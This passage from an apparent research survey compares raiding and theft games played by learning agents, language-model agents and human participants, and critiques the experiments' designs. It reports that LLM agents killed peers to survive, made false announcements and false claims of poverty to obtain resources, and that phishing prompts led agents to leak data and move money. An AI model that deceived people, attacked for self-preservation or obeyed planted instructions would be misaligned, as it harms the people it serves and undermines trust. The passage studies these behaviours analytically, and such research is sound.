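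Finally, the researchers kept each agent's usual partner away from the fire, leaving the agent with a member of the other pair. Some of these new pairs traded almost as much as usual, but many didn't trade at all. Although the agents had trained in the same world at the same time, many had learned habits that worked with only one partner. Experiments that mix separately trained groups in a raiding game should therefore test new pairings within each group first. If agents raid unfamiliar members of their own group, raids between groups are not evidence that the groups have conflicting conventions.

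## Running the game with language-model agents

The newcomers in those tests begin by raiding at random and learn from the results. An agent built on a language model starts with what the model has absorbed from human writing about theft, property, revenge and law, which may lead it to attack or hold back on its first move. This spares designers millions of training steps, but it makes behaviour harder to explain, because the payoffs, the model's training and the wording of the instructions could each produce the same raid.

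On each turn, a program writes a prompt containing the rules, what the agent can see and its notes from earlier turns. The model replies with an action:

action = π(rules, current situation, memory)

The reply also varies somewhat at random from one request to the next. A Q-learner revises its policy π after every reward, but in the studies below the language-model agent's π stays fixed throughout a run and only its inputs change. An agent that first retaliates on the tenth day would presumably have done so on the first, given the same situation and notes.

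The designer has no discount factor to set, and points matter only as far as the prompt makes them matter. Memory replaces learning, so its design matters a great deal. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let their agents keep notes for three steps, and an agent has to copy a note forward to remember a raid for longer. But each prompt lists who has attacked the agent, while Long's yes-or-no flag doesn't identify attackers.

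### Scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami placed their agents on a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and a food source gives 50. An agent can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a nearby agent, killing it and taking its energy.

To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but its percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per model.

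| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 |

One attacker wrote to its target, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The attack could gain it at most 20 units of energy, enough to stand still for about 20 more turns. With no food on the grid, both agents were going to die anyway, but they couldn't know this because they could see only their immediate surroundings.

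A dead victim can't retaliate, so this is a single encounter, in which a self-interested agent is expected to attack. The restraint of the other five models is therefore more surprising, but it is uncertain, because a model that attacks in 39% of trials would still make no attacks in six trials about 5% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pre-training on human text gives models something like a survival instinct, but their second test complicates this. They told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o's behaviour fits a survival instinct, since it attacked in most trials and went for the treasure in only a third. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half its trials, entered the poison every time, and GPT-4.1-mini, which never attacked, mostly refused. If one drive to survive lay behind both behaviours, the models that killed for energy should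 also have avoided the poison. They also claim that only larger models were aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, did.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) came closer than the previous study to varying the amount of food while holding the rest constant. Its title refers to a finding in psychology that performance peaks at a moderate level of stress. In Pasichnyk's Survival Arena, 16 agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a 9 by 9 grid. On each turn an agent gathers, moves, attacks, trades, rests or trains. It also uses up some food each turn, and dies when its food runs out.

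Pasichnyk completed 22 runs and varied only the upkeep in six of them. The grid produced 24 units of food per turn in all six, so the most agents it could feed was 24 divided by the upkeep.

| Upkeep | Agents the grid could feed | Attacks | Trades | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 76 | 11 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 85 | 12 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 63 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 61 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
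| 6 | 4 | 39 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

Agents made fewer attacks as upkeep rose, partly because they died sooner and so took fewer actions. They took 201 actions in all at an upkeep of 7, compared with 648 at an upkeep of 2. The share of actions that were attacks fell much less than the number of attacks, from 12 or 13% at the mildest level to about 9% at the harshest.

The same correction changes Pasichnyk's main result, that trade peaks under moderate pressure. Completed trades made up about 4% of actions at an upkeep of 7 and less than 2% at an upkeep of 2. The peak of 29 trades comes from a single run.

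Even at the mildest level, the grid could feed at most 12 of the 16 agents. All six runs had food shortages of varying severity, so they don't show how the agents would behave with plenty of food.

*TerraLingua* did include abundance, and its agents were most often aggressive when food was plentiful. In this world agents eat, reproduce, die of old age and leave behind texts that later agents can read. Some of them ran on GPT-5.1. The result looks like the opposite of the one from the two-agent test, but the studies differ in what an attack brings and in what they measured:

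| | Masumori and Ikegami, two agents | Pasichnyk, six runs | *TerraLingua* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food supply | None | Too little for everyone | Ranges up to abundance |
| Gain from an attack | All the victim's energy | No loot, and it uses up a token | A chosen amount of energy |
| Effect on the victim | Death | Damage | Loss of energy |
| Result | Attacks in up to 83% of trials | Fewer attacks as food gets scarcer | Most aggression under abundance |

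In the Survival Arena, an attack can help the attacker only by weakening or removing a rival for food, much like firing the beam in Gathering. In *TerraLingua*, an attacker steals from its victim, and a well-fed neighbour has more to steal. Abundance also keeps more agents alive. If agents attack any given neighbour at a constant rate, doubling the population on the same grid roughly quadruples the number of attacks, because there are twice as many agents and each has twice as many neighbours. *TerraLingua*'s result could therefore occur even if agents are no more willing to attack.

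So the findings don't contradict one another, but they don't show how scarcity affects raiding. Testing that would take running one grid at several food levels, from half to twice what the population needs. The designer should replace dead agents to keep the population constant, keep the loot constant too, and divide the number of attacks by the number of turns on which an agent has a neighbour within reach.

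Pasichnyk also reports one run without any attacks, in which upkeep was 2 and agents could reproduce by finding a willing partner. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression, but this run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns, two fixed sexual roles and an action for sending messages, any of which might explain the lack of attacks. Seven of the 19 agents died, although Pasichnyk describes this kind of competition as one that everyone survives.

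### What agents know about their neighbours

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a sustainability game in which agents occupy places in a network instead of squares on a grid. Each agent holds blocks that stand for industry and weapons. Industry can be green or polluting. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out.

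An agent can attack one neighbour per turn, and wins if it has more weapons. Both sides then lose as many weapons as the victim had, and the attacker takes one industrial block for each weapon it has left, up to the number the victim has. Suppose an agent with 5 weapons attacks one with 3 weapons and 4 industrial blocks. Each loses 3 weapons, and the attacker uses its remaining 2 to take 2 blocks. If the victim had been unarmed, the attacker would have lost no weapons and taken all 4 blocks.

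Attacks nearly tripled when agents could see their neighbours' stocks. This could happen without the agents becoming more aggressive, because an agent that can see stocks can pick out an unarmed neighbour and attack without risk, instead of having to guess which neighbours it can beat.

Yet when stocks were visible, more runs ended in coexistence and more of the biosphere survived. As in the common-pool orchard, the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm. Polluting industry is the greatest danger to the group here. Conflict may have slowed industrial growth, but a researcher would need to track what agents built after each attack to confirm this.

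The effect may not carry over to the Civilization Game, where raids don't depend on strength, but it would be worth testing in a version where owners can fight off intruders.

The researchers also let agents announce their next attack. This reduced the risk of extinction but didn't stop the attacks. Some agents made false announcements even when the prompt didn't allow lying. When the prompt explicitly allowed it, agents lied more, mainly through bluffs and diversions, with little increase in direct backstabbing.

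The prompts told all of these agents that using green energy would restore the biosphere, when it only slows the damage. An agent that overuses the biosphere may therefore be acting on a mistake, without intending to harm the group. A Q-learner could in principle discover the true effect from its rewards, but a language-model agent rereads the false rule every turn and has to notice for itself that the biosphere isn't recovering. Agents that were told the current level of the biosphere depleted it more slowly and lied less, perhaps partly because they could see that the rule was wrong.

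### Assigned moral dispositions

A designer can also tell agents what to care about. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a band of hunter-gatherers in text, without a grid. Agents lose health points over time and through injury, and regain them by collecting plants or hunting. They can share health, exchange messages, have children, and fight or rob one another.

A successful robber takes some of the victim's health, in proportion to the robber's strength. If the robbery fails, the victim decides whether to retaliate. But an animal always injures a hunter that fails, so robbing a person can be safer than hunting unless people choose to punish robbers.

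All agents have the goal of surviving and reproducing. Zhou and colleagues also gave each one of four moral types, which its children inherit:

- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.
- Kin-focused agents care for their relatives and use everyone else as it suits them.
- Reciprocal agents care for those who show similar concern for others.
- Universal agents care for everyone, whatever the others' morals.

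Over 20 runs in four settings, the reciprocal and universal types survived most reliably and selfish agents did badly. In the early finder-keeper simulations, by contrast, thieves did better than agents that respected property. In the hunter-gatherer world, agents hunt better in groups and can refuse to help those they distrust. Selfish agents also tended to eliminate one another.

But the selfish agents fail partly because of how they are defined. Children are born with very little health and usually need food from their parents, and selfish parents never feed them, so a selfish family could die out even if robbery benefited the robbers. It is fairer to compare kin-focused agents with the two types with wider moral concern, because all three feed their children and differ mainly in how they treat outsiders.

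The settings varied whether agents could see each other's moral type and how many rounds of communication they had before acting. Zhou and colleagues found that the winning type changed with the effort needed to judge others. This makes sense because reciprocal agents have to work out who deserves their help, whereas universal agents help everyone. But there were only 20 runs across the four settings, or about five each, so some of the changes between settings may be chance. If all four types were equally likely to win any run, one of them would still win at least three out of five about 41% of the time.

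A single robbery is weak evidence about the model's own inclinations, because a kin-focused or selfish agent that robs a stranger is following its instructions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and make claims only about which types survive. Their simulation is thus closer to the earlier experiments with fixed strategies than to Long's game, although a language model decides how to carry out each strategy.

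### Changing the model

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules constant and varied the language model. The simulation is a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Ten agents live there for 15 days, each with a role such as scientist, conflict mediator or resource strategist. They have more than 120 actions to choose from.

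Agents constantly lose energy and die if it reaches zero. They recharge with credits, which they earn mainly by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote. Each agent starts with 3 credits. An agent can also steal from someone nearby, taking all of the victim's credits, up to 10. The thief then runs home, and the victim and any bystanders know who did it. Agents can also punch each other and set buildings on fire. The prompt describes all three acts as crimes, but the program does not prevent them.

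The researchers ran four towns with a single model each and one with a mixture of models. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that made the simulation.

| Model | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days |
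| All four together | 352 | 3 |

The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes per day. The Gemini town's total was far higher because it lasted nearly four times as long. Crime did not determine survival. The Gemini agents all survived despite hundreds of crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and died because they neglected to keep up their energy. The GPT-5-mini town's low crime rate reflects how little its agents did, much like a learner in a raiding game that has got stuck on "stay".

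The Claude agents came closest to a peaceful society. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution. But Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent with credits left told several others that it had none and would shut down without help. The 18 claims came from a handful of episodes, since one story sent to five agents counts as five claims. Still, they show that a ban on theft can leave agents with other ways to get their neighbours' resources, which a count of thefts would not include.

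These figures describe one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report the same overall pattern, but they don't say how much the figures varied between runs. They also kept costs down by using cheaper models than the companies' best.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all of their models that were used in these experiments. The models in the Sugarscape study and the Survival Arena were already old when Emergence World ran, and by October 2026 researchers were testing GPT-6-Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenSocialJax. The results can show how a design affects behaviour, but they aren't a reliable guide to how a company's current model would act.

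### Why a Claude agent stole

The mixed town had two agents run by Claude, two by GPT-5-mini, three by Grok and three by Gemini. The table gives violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Claude figure comes from three actions by one agent, Kade. Flora, an agent run by Gemini, had been burning down buildings for days, and by the tenth day it had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora ("You burned my home twice") and then stole from it twice. In the all-Claude town, an agent with the same name and role committed no violations.

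Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI suggests in its post that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade stole only from the agent that had burned its home. An agent that had picked up a norm of stealing would probably have robbed others as well.

The incident fits a fixed policy of retaliating when someone destroys your home. Kade could have had that policy in both towns and had no reason to act on it in the first, where nobody committed arson. Nor does Kade's clean record in the Claude town reveal much by itself. That agent took 1,826 actions there and 4,122 in the mixed town. At the mixed-town rate, it would get through 1,826 actions without a violation about 26% of the time, or 64% if the threat and the two thefts count as a single outburst. (Chance is a less likely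 explanation for the whole Claude town, where ten agents went 15 days without a crime.)

Two experiments could separate drift from retaliation. In the first, the researchers would add a scripted arsonist to the all-Claude town. If the Claude agents steal only from the arsonist, provocation alone is enough to make them steal. In the second, the researchers would put Kade into a peaceful town with its memory from the end of the mixed run. If Kade steals from its neighbours there, its experiences have changed its behaviour, as drift implies.

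Violations by Grok agents fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed town, which looks like better evidence that neighbours affect an agent's behaviour. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents, but the towns also differed in which roles Grok played. In its own town it played all ten, including Anchor, a mediator whose description recommends "physical confrontations". On the first day there, Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back, and within about an hour Flora had threatened Anchor and stolen from it. In the mixed town, Gemini played both Anchor and Flora. Comparing only the three roles that Grok played in both towns would remove this difference.

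Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model and not on the role, noting that the agent in Kade's role had a violation rate of 3.6% when Grok ran it. This shows that the model matters, but the role or the course of events seems to matter too. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Flora, which had a rate of 7.8%, and Anchor, which had a rate of 0.6%. Flora and a third Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, so a figure for "Gemini" mostly reflects these two agents.

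The violation counts are inconsistent. The paper attributes 237 violations to agents in the mixed town, while the company's post gives a total of 352. A language model that classified every action counted 600, because it also included lies, failed attempts and mentions of earlier crimes. The paper lists 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another. These differences are too small to change the contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns, but they are larger than some of the effects in the table of rates.

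### Shocks in the second Emergence World

In September 2026 the company released a second experiment, Emergence World 2, in which it deliberately disturbed the towns. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial with seven identical worlds, each run by different models. *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, a Ukrainian news report from 24tv.ua, reports eight worlds, seven with a single model and one with a mixture. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, lists GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models.

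The shocks included phishing attacks and a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. In the phishing test, malicious instructions led a group of ten agents to leak information, transfer money and damage databases, and the simulated central bank caught fire. Barkley reports that in another scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group.

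These incidents are not raids in Long's sense, because an agent that transfers money in response to a forged message has been deceived and may gain nothing. To study raiding in such a town, a researcher would have to report crimes before and after each shock separately, and compare them with crimes in an undisturbed town running the same model.

The all-Grok town again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This second collapse makes it less likely that the first was due to chance. It also suggests that the first town may have ended partly because its agents failed to secure energy, and not only because they fought.

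### The wording of the prompt

The name of an action can affect a language model's choices, though it doesn't affect a Q-learner's. "Step onto the square to your left", "raid your neighbour" and "commit a robbery" are different prompts to a language model even if they have the same effect on the board.

When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt in their two-agent test, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials in six to one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from three to none. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in three. They suggest that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct. A simpler reading is that the model's behaviour depends heavily on how the prompt presents the situation. Even that is uncertain with so few trials, since a gap as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

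Their standard prompt told agents that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and the answer form for each turn had a space for naming a target. They also tried "attack and eliminate" and plain "attack", with similar results. All three wordings are violent, so these results don't show what agents would do with a neutral description, such as "action 5 transfers a neighbour's energy to you and removes it from the grid".

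Labels can also suppress an action. In Emergence World, the description of stealing calls it "a criminal act", and a model trained to avoid crime may refuse for that reason, regardless of the reward. Consistent with this, agents in the Claude town made false claims of poverty through ordinary messaging actions, whose descriptions carried no warning. Removing the criminal label from stealing without changing its effects would show how much of the Claude agents' restraint depends on the label.

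Some prompts also give agents a reason to attack. In Emergence World, every agent has a need for influence, which it can meet by writing, getting proposals passed or acting physically, including by punching. The prompt also says that violence is criminal, but an agent that punches someone may still be pursuing a need that the designers gave it. The prompt encourages action in general, too, by warning agents that they lose energy and influence faster when they talk and observe.

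The studies differ in how strongly they tell agents to survive:

| Study | Instruction about survival |
|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Agents learn that they die when their energy runs out, but receive no goal |
| Pasichnyk | Agents die without food, and receive no advice on strategy |
| Zhou and colleagues | The aim is to survive and reproduce |
| Akkil and colleagues | The ultimate goal is to live and thrive, with a warning in capitals about death |

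When a starving agent attacked in the last two studies, it may simply have been trying to follow its instructions. The prompts in *Artificial Leviathan* even explicitly recommended robbery. When a prompt states no goal, a line such as "if your energy drops below zero, you die" still makes survival an obvious one, though the agent is free to value something else.

The Civilization Game would be well suited to separating the effects of wording from those of incentives, because its payoffs are simple. A designer could describe the same move as a step, a raid or a crime, and include or omit an instruction to survive, which makes six versions. The designer would need about 40 runs of each version to distinguish one where raids occur in half of the runs from one where they occur in a fifth.

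Experimenters should also vary the bonus for raiding. If agents raid as often for a bonus of 0 as for a bonus of 10, the bonus isn't motivating them. Captured land still yields income, so experimenters also need a version in which the bonus is 0 and the raider gives the square back. If an agent still raids when it gains nothing, the cause is more likely to be the prompt or the model's training than greed.

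## Comparing the results with human behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a result applies to people is to have them play the raiding game themselves. The researcher gives them the same rules, board, payoffs and information as the software agents, and pays them for their points. The researcher then compares how much people and agents raid at the start, how this changes during play, and how much difference a ruler or another institution makes.

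Similar raiding rates at the start are the weakest evidence that agents behave like people. Agents that move at random on Long's board raid on about 29% of their moves. If people also began at 29%, that would probably be a coincidence, because people, unlike random agents, have reasons for raiding. Similar changes in raiding over time are better evidence, since they depend on how players respond to one another. For drawing lessons about government, the most important comparison is how an institution affects agents and people. A simulation could get that effect right even if it got the amount of raiding wrong.

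It is hard to compare how quickly agents and people change their behaviour. Each of Long's agents had 62,500 turns in a run, and a person who moved every five seconds would need about 87 hours to take as many. Researchers can therefore compare only the direction of change when the agents are Q-learners. Agents built on language models, however, can play the same number of rounds as people.

Researchers also have to decide in advance how close counts as a match. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) set the allowed margins before running the agents. For example, for contributions to a shared fund, the whole 90% confidence interval had to lie within 10 percentage points of the human average. This test is stricter than checking for a statistically significant difference, because a small study can miss even a large difference.

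### Stealing, working and defending

One of the closest human counterparts to a raiding game is an experiment with students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues (2012), in *Security of Property as a Public Good*, describe its first stage, with 555 participants in fixed groups of five. In each of 24 periods, a student divided 10 effort tokens among up to four activities:

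- Production earned 15 wealth tokens for the first effort token and less for each further one, down to 1 for the tenth.
- Theft took 10 wealth tokens from a chosen victim for each effort token, if it succeeded.
- Private protection cut the chance of a successful theft from that student by 10 percentage points per token.
- Collective protection, which only some groups had, cut it by 6 points per token for everyone in the group, up to a limit of 72 points.

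If all students put everything into production, each would earn 70 wealth tokens per period. But from the fourth token on, each token earns less in production than the 10 it would earn in theft, so a self-interested student should put 3 tokens into production and 7 into theft. If everyone does this, each earns 39. Theft here only moves wealth from one student to another, and the group loses because students who steal put less effort into production. In the Civilization Game, a raid itself lowers the two agents' combined score by 15 points.

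Students stole less than half as much as standard theory predicts. Depending on the country, up to 40% of them stole nothing in the first period, and theft then increased as the game went on. The theory predicts theft from the first period because students knew when the game would end. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last period, which removes the reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first.

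Long's plain Q-learners, by contrast, raided from the start. To make the game resemble this experiment, a designer would have to give the agents some initial reluctance to raid and then see whether it wears off when others raid them.

Voluntary collective protection helped only a little. In a third version, groups could vote to make contributions compulsory, and everyone then had to contribute the median amount proposed. If each student has to give 3 tokens, a token spent on theft brings in only 2.8 wealth tokens on average, and students earn more by putting the other 7 into production. Everyone then earns 64 per period, which achieves 81% of the possible gain from 39 to 70. The groups that could vote achieved 48% of the possible gain. Students from countries with better political institutions were more willing to vote for compulsory contributions.

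### Talking about theft

The same researchers found that conversation worked better than the vote. In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (2016), Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues let some groups exchange typed messages for a few minutes before the first period and after every fourth one. The students could promise anything, and nobody could match a name in the chat to a player in the game, so self-interested players should have ignored the promises. Powell and Wilson had tried something narrower in 2008. According to Campos-Ortiz and colleagues, they put people in a Hobbesian state of nature and then let them pledge support for a non-binding agreement not to steal.

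| | No discussion | Discussion | Discussion, sources of wealth hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 36.6% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| Groups averaging at least 8 tokens on production | 0 of 37 | 25 of 40 | 18 of 39 |
| Groups averaging more than 9.5 | 0 of 37 | 20 of 40 | 14 of 39 |

The last column shows a test of whether discussion works by helping groups punish thieves. The students in this test could see how much wealth the others had, but not whether it came from work or theft, so thieves were harder to identify. They did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Groups that talked more about punishing thieves by stealing from them did no better than others, but theft was lower in groups where more members had agreed on a plan that didn't mention punishment. This suggests that agreement mattered more than fear of punishment, though threats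 may still have helped, since groups whose members already distrusted each other may have made more of them.

Long's game is hard to apply to people because its agents can't talk and, without a ruler, retaliation is the main thing that could restrain them. A version for comparison with people would need to let agents send messages, which language-model agents could write.

### A ruler over human predators

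Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested a ruler whose subjects stay free to steal. Ten students chose in each of 30 rounds to be producers or predators, which the instructions called "Type B" and "Type A". Producers divided their time between producing and defending, and predators took a share of what all the producers made. If D is the ratio of defence to production and θ measures how effective predators are, the payoffs have a simple relation:

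producer's payoff / predator's payoff = D / θ

Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4, so predators earn more unless producers spend at least 77% of their time on defence. Each producer prefers to spend less than that when predators are few. The predicted result is 7 predators and 3 producers, with the producers defending 70% of the time.

In the sessions with a ruler, an eleventh student first chose how much time every producer had to spend on defence. The ruler earned the same as a producer and could not change the choice later. If the ruler chose 80%, D is 4 and production pays more than predation, so predation should disappear. The table compares the predictions with the averages over the last ten rounds.

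| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| No ruler: time producers spent on defence | 70% | 56% |
| No ruler: predators out of 10 | 7 | Slightly more than 7 |
| Ruler: time producers spent on defence | 80% | 79% |
| Ruler: predators out of 10 | 0 | 0.57 |

There were only three sessions of each kind, but the difference is large. If the ruler had no effect, the three sessions with a ruler would have the three lowest numbers of predators only 5% of the time. In one session without a ruler, everyone chose to be a predator in two rounds, so there was nothing to steal.

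The rulers occasionally lowered defence to 70%, hoping that everyone would keep producing. Each producer would then have earned $1.80 instead of $1.20. But a lone predator would have earned about $2.26, and the attempts had little success.

Long's ruler also ended raiding, but by stopping every agent from moving. Duffy and Kim's ruler made predation less profitable than work and left people free to choose between them, which is closer to what Hobbes had in mind. Because raiding ended for different reasons, neither result supports the other's explanation. Duffy and Kim also gave their ruler the same interests as the producers, so their experiment can't show what people would do under a ruler that could enrich itself.

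These students behaved much more as self-interest predicts than the students in the five-country experiment did. The neutral labels may be one reason, since someone choosing "Type A" may not think of it as stealing. But the games also differ in group size and in whether a player can work and steal in the same round, so only a direct test of the labels could confirm that they made a difference.

Earlier experiments support some of the economists' models that treat raiding as a matter of degree. According to Duffy and Kim, people in the experiments of Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) produced less when fighting became more effective. Under some rules for fighting, the poorer member of a pair also caught up with the richer one, as those models predict. The models can therefore help predict the direction of a change even when people don't fight exactly as much as predicted.

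### Property without a ruler

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, asked whether people would come to respect each other's property without anyone forcing them to. Participants could specialise in making different goods and exchange them, but they could also take each other's goods at no cost. In this line of experiments, players earn cash for the red and blue items in their house when time runs out (*Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments*, Economist Writing Every Day, 2023).

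Only some groups came to respect property. In those groups, people organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit from an end to theft, and then acted on this. Giving people ways to protect their goods made results worse on average. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a public demonstration of the game in which students scolded and teased each other in the chat while, in Wilson's words, "boldly taking items from each other".

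In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave people a commodity they could use to earn money, plunder others or defend themselves. Letting them form protective groups and pool their resources did not increase cooperation and may have increased conflict. In *Artificial Leviathan*, by contrast, groups merged until one ruler remained, but the simulation's rules made submission permanent. Groups do not necessarily bring peace when members can leave or use their combined strength against outsiders.

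*The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011) reports the human experiment closest to a grid-world game. People controlled avatars that foraged and fought for food items worth cash. When the food lay in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win a fight, which resembles the convention that owners keep what they hold and intruders yield. When food was spread evenly, damaging fights were rare and arriving first gave no such advantage.

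A designer could easily test this result on a board by keeping the total income from land constant and either spreading it evenly or concentrating it in a few rich squares. If agents behave like people, they should defer to whoever arrived first only on the uneven board. The Civilization Game can't show this because all its squares are equally valuable and owners can't fight off intruders.

Kimbrough (2010) made the fullest use of the three-step procedure in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, running software agents and people under the same rules. The agents returned favours and gradually shifted towards whatever earned more. Kimbrough set their parameters to match human behaviour when the rules protected property, then used the agents to predict what people would do once theft was possible.

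The prediction failed because people in five of the six sessions developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which they used theft as a form of exchange, and the agents had no such option. When Kimbrough made the convention available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like people. A simulation that matches human behaviour under one institution can therefore fail under another because people think of something its designer left out.

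### Language models in classic experiments

Language-model agents are trained on text about human institutions, so they might anticipate such inventions. Bin Tareaf compared 12 models with published human data, but in classic economic games rather than a raiding game. In one game, four copies of the same model each received 20 points per round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each point in the fund returned 0.4 points to each of the four agents, so the contributor lost 0.6 points and the other three gained 1.2 in total. Eleven models completed enough runs of this game to compare.

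| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| First-round contribution | About 50% of the endowment | Matched by 8 of 11 |
| Last-round contribution | About 15% | Matched by none of 11 |
| Change over ten rounds | Falls | Rises in 7, stays the same in 3, falls in 1 |
| Effect of allowing punishment | Raises contributions | Lowers them in 4 of 9 |

Even at the start, the matching averages overstate how closely the models resemble people. Three of the eight matching models contributed almost exactly the same share in every run, whereas a human average of half includes people who give everything and people who give nothing.

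Contributions fall in human groups largely because many people stop giving when they see others giving less. A simple program that follows this rule cut its contributions from 48% of its endowment to 7%, much as people do. The language models may have kept contributing because each played with copies of itself and met few free-riders. A mixed group would test this better. In OpenSocialJax, Claude did stop leaving apples to regrow when it shared an orchard with models that took them.

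The punishment result is more worrying for anyone who wants to test a ruler or a fine on language-model agents before applying it to people. Agents could give up 1 point to take 3 points from another agent, and most models did so in nearly every run. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Falling contributions could also have provoked the punishment, but that would not explain why contributions were lower than in games without punishment. The comparison with people rests on a single experiment.

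The same study found that the presentation of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. Listing the two actions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Another model seemed to repeat a pattern from its training data. Even when cooperation had the higher payoff in every round, it cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, as people tend to do when defection has the higher payoff. A raiding game with unusual rules would give models fewer familiar patterns to repeat, although their training data will still include Hobbes's ideas about conflict.

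These models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the leading models. A simpler learner, which used basic trial and error, was closer to people in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperated in 42% of rounds, within the human range of 20 to 50%, while every language model fell outside that range. But in the common-fund game, its contributions dropped by only 3 percentage points.

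### Arnold's objections

The philosopher Eckhart Arnold doubts that we can learn much about people from games of this kind. Arnold mainly criticises the work of Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that tit-for-tat did well. In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, Arnold argues that such simulations prove at best that an outcome can follow from the program's assumptions, not that it can happen in reality. Despite the popularity of Axelrod's simulations, Arnold found no case in which anyone had successfully validated them against real events.

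In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Arnold says a simulation can explain a situation only if it includes every factor that matters causally and its results stay the same when its inputs vary within their margin of error.

Long's Civilization Game fails as an account of human behaviour for two reasons. First, its agents can't talk, whereas discussion more than halved theft in the experiment by Ahn and colleagues. Second, its results can depend on small differences in the agents' patience, and nobody can measure a real community's patience that precisely. For example, a reprisal that doesn't return the captured land deters raiding at a discount factor of 0.92 but not at 0.94.

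Dai and colleagues list further dangers that Arnold sees in modelling, including making arbitrary choices where data are lacking and neglecting causes that are hard to formalise. Long's game does both. The bonus of 10 and the penalty of 25 are not based on any measurement, and the game leaves out reputation, one of Hobbes's three motives for invasion.

Arnold doesn't reject all simulations. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and whole neighbourhoods become segregated as a result. Researchers can check this mechanism by finding out why real families move. By the same standard, the simple program that reproduced the decline in contributions is a good model, because its rule comes from experiments on how people respond to one another's contributions.

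Dai and colleagues answer that simulations let researchers explore social phenomena that are hard to test in the real world. This is a weak reply, because the same difficulty makes it hard to tell when the simulation is wrong.

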